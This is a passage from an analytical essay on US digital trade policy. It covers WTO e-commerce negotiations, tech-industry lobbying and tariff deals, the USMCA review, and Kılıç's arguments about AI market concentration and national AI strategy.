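Industry objected at once. CCIA (2023) said the United States was abandoning core rules, one of which it had followed for 25 years. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to NSC and NEC on Digital Trade and WTO* (2023), business associations expressed "profound concern and disappointment" to President Biden's security and economic advisers. They warned that governments make cyberattacks easier when they force companies to disclose source code.

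Congressional leaders protested too. CSIS's *USTR Upends U.S. Negotiating Position on Cross-Border Data Flows* makes the best procedural complaint, that Congress had approved these objectives by 385 votes to 41 in the House and 89 to 10 in the Senate. Those votes were on the USMCA as a whole, so they show that Congress accepted the data rules as part of a large package, but not whether members had a view on data localisation.

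Kılıç welcomed the decision three weeks later in the CIGI article *Washington Takes a Step Toward Greater Openness in Digital Trade* (2023). She connected it with Biden's executive order on AI and saw the government aligning its trade policy with its technology policy. Negotiators had drafted the rules about ten years earlier, before ChatGPT and before most people worried about misinformation on social media. She wanted the United States to take "a deep breath" and consult its competition, consumer and labour agencies, as well as small businesses and workers, before negotiating again. The decision matched what she had been asking for, but there is no public evidence that she influenced it.

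She expected Congress to use the new freedom to regulate Big Tech, but the clearest early uses were for national security. In April 2024 Congress barred data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information, from sending Americans' sensitive data to countries such as China. A Justice Department rule restricting bulk transfers took effect a year later. Rangel and colleagues say the 2024 law would have violated the data-flow rule the United States had proposed at the WTO.

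The security exception would determine whether it would also have lost in a dispute. US trade agreements since the one with Singapore in 2003 have let each government decide what its essential security requires. The WTO's exception is narrower, and in December 2022 panels rejected US attempts to rely on it in two cases. The 2024 law is therefore a good argument for a wide security exception, but a weaker one against data-flow rules in general.

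### The agreement without the data rules

The American withdrawal ended a deadlock. With no prospect of agreement on data, the three convenors published what they called a stabilised text in July 2024 that left out rules on data flows, data localisation and source code. It mainly covers electronic signatures, contracts and invoices, paperless customs, online payments, consumer protection and personal data protection. Members also promise not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions.

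Many of the agreement's duties are mild. A member need only "endeavour" to adopt a modern legal framework for electronic transactions. It must not reject a contract merely because the parties made it electronically, unless its own law provides otherwise. The agreement does not apply to government procurement and mostly leaves out government-held data. It also offers developing countries technical assistance and time to implement it.

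The United States did not support this text either, partly because the text uses the WTO's narrow security exception. This objection is harder to understand now that the text no longer includes the data rules, since fewer American security measures could conflict with the remaining rules.

The participants asked the WTO's General Council in February and December 2025 to add the agreement to the organisation's rulebook, but did not get the required consensus. At the ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026, 66 members with about 70% of world trade decided to apply the agreement among themselves in the meantime. The United States is not one of them. The agreement will take effect once 45 of the 66 have formally accepted it.

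The Third World Network, an advocacy group based in Malaysia, objects that WTO rules do not provide for such an "interim arrangement". The objection is fair where it concerns the use of the WTO's name and staff, but states may make a treaty among themselves, and by its own terms this one creates no duties for anyone else. In July the United States and Brazil joined India and Pakistan in questioning the agreement's status at the WTO, while Singapore and China defended it, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026).

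By the autumn the group had 67 members, some still at an early stage. On 14 October the Swiss government opened a public consultation that runs until 28 January 2027 (Ziegler, 2026, in *WTO*).

The Yaoundé conference also failed to renew the WTO-wide ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions, in place since 1998. The United States wanted a permanent or very long extension and Brazil would accept only about two years, according to Down To Earth's *WTO MC14* (2026). The ban lapsed on 30 March.

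The American position at the end of 2026 is therefore mixed. The government wants a lasting ban on digital customs duties, yet it has stayed out of the new e-commerce agreement, whose members promise not to charge them. It also has not returned to mutual promises on data, since its tariff deals with Malaysia and Cambodia place data-flow obligations only on those two countries.

In 2021 Kılıç feared that the JSI would extend the CPTPP's rules on data and source code to most of the world. It has not done so, but the countries that want those rules still put them in smaller agreements, where a poorer country has fewer allies in the negotiations.

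### The case for open data flows

CSIS and ITIF, the Washington think tanks that defend the USMCA's digital chapter, argue that binding data rules protect American exporters from a growing number of barriers. In 2021 ITIF counted 144 restrictions on data flows in 62 countries. Rangel and colleagues reply that governments adopted 769 potentially restrictive measures on iron and steel between 2009 and 2021, yet world exports of these products reached $586 billion in 2021. The comparison is poor because steel prices rose sharply that year and the export figure does not measure how much more countries would have traded without the measures.

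Defenders of the rules also worry about China. The Hinrich Foundation's *Why does the US hate digital trade?* (2023) warned that the American reversal gave China and others implicit permission to turn against the rules. Events partly support this warning, since China now defends a WTO agreement that imposes no data-flow obligations on it, while the United States remains outside. But China had refused data-flow commitments from the start. The United States could have kept its proposals or made a deal with a smaller group, but it had little chance of getting China to accept binding data-flow rules.

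If data-flow rules increase trade, a government might accept some loss of policy space in return. Sisto and van der Marel tried to measure the gain in *The Trade Effects of AI Provisions in PTAs*, written for ECIPE, a Brussels think tank that favours open trade. They found 537 provisions relevant to AI in 137 preferential trade agreements (PTAs), which give members better terms than outsiders. The provisions cover matters such as digital customs duties, data protection, data flows and source code, and few mention AI. About 60% are binding.

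The authors used a gravity model, which economists use to estimate how a policy changes trade between pairs of countries. In simplified form it is:

exports(i,j,t) = exp[a + b × agreement(i,j,t) + c × depth(i,j,t) + exporter-year, importer-year and pair effects] × error

Here i is the exporting country, j the importing country and t the year. "Depth" measures how many of the relevant provisions the pair has agreed, on a scale from 0 to 1, and c measures its effect. The other terms remove influences such as a boom in one country, or a shared language that makes two countries trade heavily anyway. The model also includes a separate time trend for each pair. The analysis covers only sectors where European firms use AI at or above the median rate.

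They estimated that binding provisions are associated with 13.2% more trade in these sectors and non-binding ones with 11.8%. The 1.4-percentage-point gap is too small to support a preference for binding rules. The estimates come from separate regressions and are significant only at the 10% level, a weak standard. Both lose significance in checks that add earlier or later values of the depth measure.

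But the similarity does not prove that binding promises are useless. Many agreements contain both binding and non-binding promises, which makes their effects hard to separate, and a government may take a non-binding promise seriously because the same agreement contains enforceable ones.

The breakdown by subject is more relevant to Kılıç. Binding provisions on data flows had no significant effect on trade, while non-binding ones had a positive effect. Binding provisions on data protection were also associated with more trade. The trade figures end in 2020, when few countries had had binding data-flow rules for long, so a real benefit could have gone undetected. But a developing country that signs a binding data-flow rule is still certain to lose some policy space, and the best estimate the rule's advocates can offer does not show that it would increase trade more than a non-binding promise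 to cooperate.

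## Big Tech lobbying, concentration in AI and national AI policy

Kılıç believes that large companies' requests shaped digital trade rules. In an essay for Harvard's Carr Center, written a few weeks after President Trump's second inauguration in January 2025, she traces the relationship between technology companies and the US government back to the 1990s. US governments let the companies regulate themselves at home, and the USTR protected them abroad. The companies gave the Obama administration advice, services and even staff, and they got an enforceable e-commerce chapter in the TPP.

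### From company requests to treaty text

Each year, trade associations send the USTR lists of foreign laws that their members object to. The USTR then publishes the National Trade Estimate, a report on barriers to American exports, and presses other governments to remove them. Kılıç objects that many of these "barriers" are ordinary laws on privacy, competition or fundamental rights, and that the label "digital protectionism" makes regulation look like cheating. Governments also negotiate in private, so critics rarely see a draft while they can still change it. The UK group's call for wider consultation was meant to address this problem.

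The label is sometimes fair. In its November 2025 filing on the USMCA, CCIA complains about Mexican rules for payment companies that use cloud services. A company whose main provider is American needs a backup provider that either has facilities in Mexico or has an owner from another country. This requirement may be a sensible precaution in case one government cuts off a provider. But foreign providers also wait longer for approval than local ones, which is harder to defend.

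Proving that a company's request caused a government's decision is difficult because companies and governments often want the same thing. According to CCIA, American companies sold about $75 billion of digitally enabled services to Canada and Mexico in 2024, and any US administration would have its own reasons to protect those sales. A record showing that officials acted because a company asked them to would be better evidence.

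### The tariff deals since 2025

In October 2024 CCIA gave the USTR a list of 395 barriers in 54 countries. The following February it asked the new Trump administration for a "firm response" to measures in 23 of those countries. Rudnitzki, Pradipta and colleagues (2026) report in *How the United States Used Tariff Deals to Weaken Tech Regulation* that by the end of 2025 the United States had put digital clauses into deals or draft deals with at least ten countries, many of which wanted relief from Trump's tariffs.

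Kılıç told the reporters that the deals "address all the pain points of tech companies" and impose one-sided obligations. She said the companies presented their priorities and the government acted on them, and that "this never happened before". Her own history of the TPP contradicts that last remark. It is the method that is new. The TPP's members bargained for years and accepted mutual obligations, while these governments made promises within months under threat of tariffs.

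Indonesia was the first to agree. In July 2025 it promised "certainty" that companies could transfer personal data to the United States, and the US tariff on its goods fell from 32% to 19%. The two countries signed a final agreement on 19 February 2026. Rudnitzki and colleagues say the agreement treats the United States as a trusted destination for data. Indonesian press groups fear that it will also make platforms' support for news publishers voluntary instead of mandatory.

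CCIA had named Indonesia's data protection law among its priorities, so the agreement closely matches its request. The law requires consent for transfers abroad only where the destination lacks comparable protection and the exporter has not arranged binding safeguards, conditions the reporters leave out. American companies could therefore have used contracts, as they do in Europe. The agreement spares them this work, but it also means Indonesia gives up its own judgement of American privacy law.

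Malaysia, Cambodia, Thailand and South Korea promised not to discriminate against American digital services. Kılıç says this promise leaves a country unable to regulate digital services at all, because a law on search engines, for example, would in practice apply only to American companies. This goes too far, since a law for all large platforms would also cover China's TikTok and, in South Korea, the local search company Naver. The danger is greatest for laws with size thresholds that only American companies meet. Malaysia tried to protect itself with a footnote preserving its right to regulate in the public interest, but the version on the White House website omits it.

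The pressure also reaches countries that have signed no agreement. Brazil's Senate passed a bill to regulate AI at the end of 2024, and the lower house was due to vote on it in 2025 but did not. CCIA had listed the bill as a priority. Another business group, the National Foreign Trade Council, complained that the bill treats low-risk and high-risk uses alike and would make developers pay for Brazilian content used in training (NFTC (2025)). A Brazilian campaigner blames the tariffs for the delay. The tariffs may have contributed, but AI bills also stall for domestic reasons, and Brazil passed a strict child-safety law for online services in 2025.

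The evidence that US officials acted at companies' request is firmer in the case of a Brazilian bill on streaming services. According to the news agency Agência Pública, technology lobbyists asked the US embassy to intervene, and it sent an economic adviser to the Brazilian Senate to argue against a vote. The vote did not take place, although the senators may have had other reasons to drop the matter.

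Canada's digital services tax is the clearest case of a government giving way. The 3% tax would have fallen mainly on American companies. Canada withdrew it at the end of June 2025, although no trade panel had ruled against it. The finance department said it did so to advance trade talks with the United States. The repeal became law on 26 March 2026, according to ICPA.

CCIA denies a direct link between the tariff deals and delays in regulation, and says the relationship varies by country. This is a fair reply to the broadest version of the charge but not to the Canadian case. In February 2026, the month Indonesia signed, the US Supreme Court struck down Trump's international tariffs, which weakened the threat behind the deals. But the administration has other tariff powers, including one that CCIA had asked it to use against digital rules.

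### Canada's sovereign cloud

In August 2025 Shared Services Canada, the federal government's IT agency, asked suppliers whether they could offer a "sovereign" cloud. Government data would stay in Canada, and no supplier could take part if a foreign law let another government access the data without Canada's written consent. The second condition would exclude Amazon, Microsoft and Google, because the US CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand data from American providers wherever they store it. On 31 March 2026 the US Trade Representative listed the plan in its report on trade barriers (Smith, 2026, *U.S. cites Canada's cloud sovereignty push as a trade irritant*).

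Tiran Rahimian Bajgiran, a fellow at the Law Commission of Canada, wrote in Policy Options (2026) that CCIA had filed its comments on the USMCA in November and the USTR had adopted their framing in March, so industry advocacy had "become state policy" within four months.

But CCIA does not mention Canada's sovereign cloud in that November filing. Its complaints about Canada are about the digital services tax and laws that make platforms fund news and Canadian programmes, and its cloud complaint is about Mexico. Somebody in the industry may still have raised the Canadian plan, because CCIA sends the USTR separate comments for the barriers report and other associations write too. American officials could also have found the plan themselves, because Shared Services Canada had published it.

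The rest of the barriers report suggests a general policy. In *The Global Battle for Data Control*, Geist (2026) counted more than 30 countries that the barriers report criticises for restrictions on data or cloud services. The report uses the term "sovereign cloud", which did not appear in the 2025 edition. It also criticises French, Japanese, Bolivian and Colombian measures that favour local suppliers or local storage, but never mentions the CLOUD Act, which is one reason governments want such measures. CCIA (2026) welcomed the report's attention to cloud restrictions. Industry and government agree on the subject, though this does not show which of them raised it first.

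The listing has no legal force. Canada has invoked a national security exception that exempts the purchase from its trade agreements, and the USMCA's digital chapter does not cover government procurement anyway. The dispute therefore supports Kılıç's view of American pressure but not her view that trade rules are what constrain governments.

### Her USMCA paper and the 2026 review

Kılıç had hoped that the USMCA's first review, due in July 2026, would reopen the digital chapter. *From NAFTA to Surveillance Capitalism* (Kilic, 2025) traces that chapter to two decisions of the 1990s: the North American Free Trade Agreement, which set the trade framework, and the Clinton administration's 1997 e-commerce policy, which favoured minimal regulation and left industry to govern itself. Digital technology has since spread through the whole economy, yet in her view the USMCA still protects "surveillance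 capitalism", the business of profiting from data collected on people's behaviour. She argues that the rules conflict with industrial policy, social needs and democratic oversight.

In her Carr Center essay, Kılıç had already told the Trump administration how it could test its promises to workers. Because algorithms now influence hiring, wages and working conditions, she wanted the review to examine whether the treaty leaves room for laws on workplace surveillance and AI transparency.

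Public Citizen's *Big Tech Pushes for More Giveaways in USMCA Review* (2025) found that nearly every major industry group had instead asked the USTR to keep the whole digital chapter. CCIA also proposed an annex on AI. Under it, the three governments would promise to let developers train models on copyrighted work without liability, to avoid arbitrary thresholds of users or computing power that put particular suppliers at a disadvantage, and not to demand a model's weights "as a condition for marketing an AI application".

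The promise about thresholds could limit governments more than the provision on weights, which critics have concentrated on. Laws meant for the largest companies nearly always need some kind of threshold. The proposed ban on requiring weights covers only conditions for marketing, so a regulator could still ask for them during an investigation. The annex is an industry proposal that the US government has not published as its own, although Bajgiran calls it something "the U.S. is proposing".

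On 1 July the United States refused to extend the USMCA for another 16 years. The agreement stays in force until 2036, with a review every year (Mendoza, 2026, *North America Trade Deal Faces Yearly Review*). Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, raised the concern that China could use Canada as a back door into the American market (Global News, *U.S. flags concerns over Canada's ties to China*). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, pressed Trump again to renew the agreement at a summit in China on 18 November. He described the talks as "two steps forward, one step back" (Percival, 2026, *Canada, Mexico Press Trump to Renew USMCA Trade Pact*).

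The digital chapter has not changed, so neither the rethink Kılıç wanted nor the annex the industry wanted has happened. ITIF is still asking for a ban on digital services taxes and wants to turn the chapter into one on the "digital economy and security". CCIA had asked the administration to renew the treaty for the longest possible term, and the administration did the opposite, which counts against the idea that technology companies dictate American trade policy. The companies seem to do much better when their wishes fit the president's plans.

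### Concentration and dependence

In *AI, Innovation and the Public Good*, a March 2025 paper for CIGI, Kılıç argues that AI policy should change because a few large technology companies control most of what a new AI developer needs. With few exceptions, start-ups and research laboratories rent computing power from Microsoft, Amazon or Google and rely on them to reach customers. The large companies also hold the biggest data sets, recruit many of the best researchers, and increasingly do the basic research that industry used to leave to universities, most of which cannot afford the computers it requires.

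The EU's AI Factories programme lets European start-ups train models on public supercomputers, but this solves only part of the problem. A company whose model succeeds must run it for thousands of customers at once, and Kılıç expects it to go to an American cloud provider for that.

Three American companies hold 85% of Canada's cloud market, according to Global News' *3 U.S. tech firms own 85% of Canada's cloud market, report says* (2026). When Amazon closed its Quebec warehouses in January 2025, the federal government reviewed its business with the company. Smith writes that officials concluded they had little leverage because the government relied so heavily on Amazon's cloud.

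Kılıç thinks most national AI strategies make concentration in AI worse because they amount to plans for adopting AI. A ministry that builds its school services around one company's models gets a working product, but its staff learn to use that company's tools, and switching becomes expensive. She says too little about the benefits of adoption. A hospital that uses foreign software to read scans may treat patients sooner, and a domestic version would not be worth making them wait.

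She is just as sceptical about foreign-owned data centres. During the Kenyan president's visit to Washington in 2024, Microsoft announced a US$1 billion package for Kenya that included a data centre, and promoted it as a driver of development across East Africa. Kılıç argues that data centres mainly serve the companies that own them. They bring some construction jobs but few lasting skills, use a lot of energy and water, and leave the "kill switch" under foreign control. Governments compete to host them with subsidies and tax breaks, which further weakens the governments' position.

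The Kenyan example is less clear than she suggests. The package also promised training and AI models in local languages, the kind of benefits she wants governments to ask for. She cites only the announcement and gives no figures on what Kenya received. She is right, though, that a government offering public money or cheap power should demand training, environmental safeguards and help for local industry in return.

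### Five measures for a national innovation system

The CIGI paper groups its proposals under the national innovation system, the framework from her 2014 book. Kılıç wants governments to:

- study local needs and capabilities before copying a foreign policy;
- choose priorities that build domestic skills, link universities with local companies, and use public purchasing to support them;
- fund AI research, including work on security, privacy and interpretability (how a model reaches its outputs), on computers that the large companies don't control;
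- reorganise public institutions so that ministries work together, as Finland did with a research council chaired by its prime minister;
- bring trade, competition and industrial policy into line with one another.

Her example of bad copying is the GDPR. Many countries adopted similar laws without the regulators, legal tools or expertise to enforce them. Local companies carry the cost of compliance, while large foreign companies face little enforcement. Indonesia fits this description. It passed a data protection law in 2022, but by April 2026 the president had still not appointed the authority that should enforce it.

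Kılıç partly blames data-flow rules, which she says often shield large companies from local privacy law. But these rules do not stop a regulator from fining a foreign company that misuses data, and a country without a working regulator could not impose such fines under any treaty.

She also advises countries to start with smaller models, which need less computing power and can serve a particular purpose. She opens the paper with R1, the model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It performed similarly to OpenAI's best models at lower cost and on less advanced chips. R1 showed that a newcomer could compete, but a small country could not easily do the same, because DeepSeek had the backing of a wealthy Chinese hedge fund and a large pool of engineers to hire from.

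Kılıç would rather have competition authorities block mergers or make companies sell assets than supervise their conduct for years, because conduct rules are hard to monitor and soon go out of date. The argument is reasonable, but merger control does not limit growth from a company's own spending, which now accounts for much of the concentration in computing power. A small country's authority would also struggle to undo a merger between two American companies.

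She is least convincing when she calls industrial policy and the "neoliberal trade agenda" fundamentally incompatible. Japan belongs to the CPTPP and has a strict digital agreement with the United States, but it runs a ¥72.5 billion subsidy programme that helps domestic companies buy AI chips and build computing centres, and largely excludes foreign companies. The USTR complains about the programme, but Japan has kept it. The USMCA's investment chapter also lets a government tie a subsidy to training workers or doing research locally, though not to buying local goods. Trade rules constrain industrial policy, especially data localisation and local-content requirements, but they allow most of her five measures.

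### The cost of independence

The Tony Blair Institute and Brookings, think tanks in London and Washington, object that self-sufficiency in AI is too expensive for most countries. Spending by the largest companies supports their objection. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan up to about $740 billion in capital spending for 2026, according to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). That is more than five times Kenya's annual output, and at that rate the companies would spend the value of Microsoft's Kenyan package about every twelve hours.

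Kılıç does not ask every country to match this. She wants "some degree of digital sovereignty", even on a modest scale, and warns against chasing large models. But she also writes that industrial policy can succeed only if it builds a digital ecosystem independent of American and Chinese giants. That aim is far more expensive, and she does not estimate the cost of either. Her historical examples are inconclusive. Japan and South Korea built strong industries with government support, but she mentions only in passing that some Latin American attempts failed and does not examine why.

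In its October 2025 framework on digital sovereignty, Canada's government said that complete autonomy was impossible because the digital world is so interconnected.

The smaller aim has become easier since she wrote. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and only months behind the leading American ones. A government can adapt one to its own language and laws without paying to train it, and the developer cannot switch off a copy that runs on the government's own machines. Such models help most with sensitive work such as tax and health records, where a model a few months behind will often be good enough.

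The government would still need chips from a few foreign suppliers, engineers to maintain the system, and enough computing power to serve the public. It would also depend on Chinese companies continuing to publish their models, which they could stop doing at any time.
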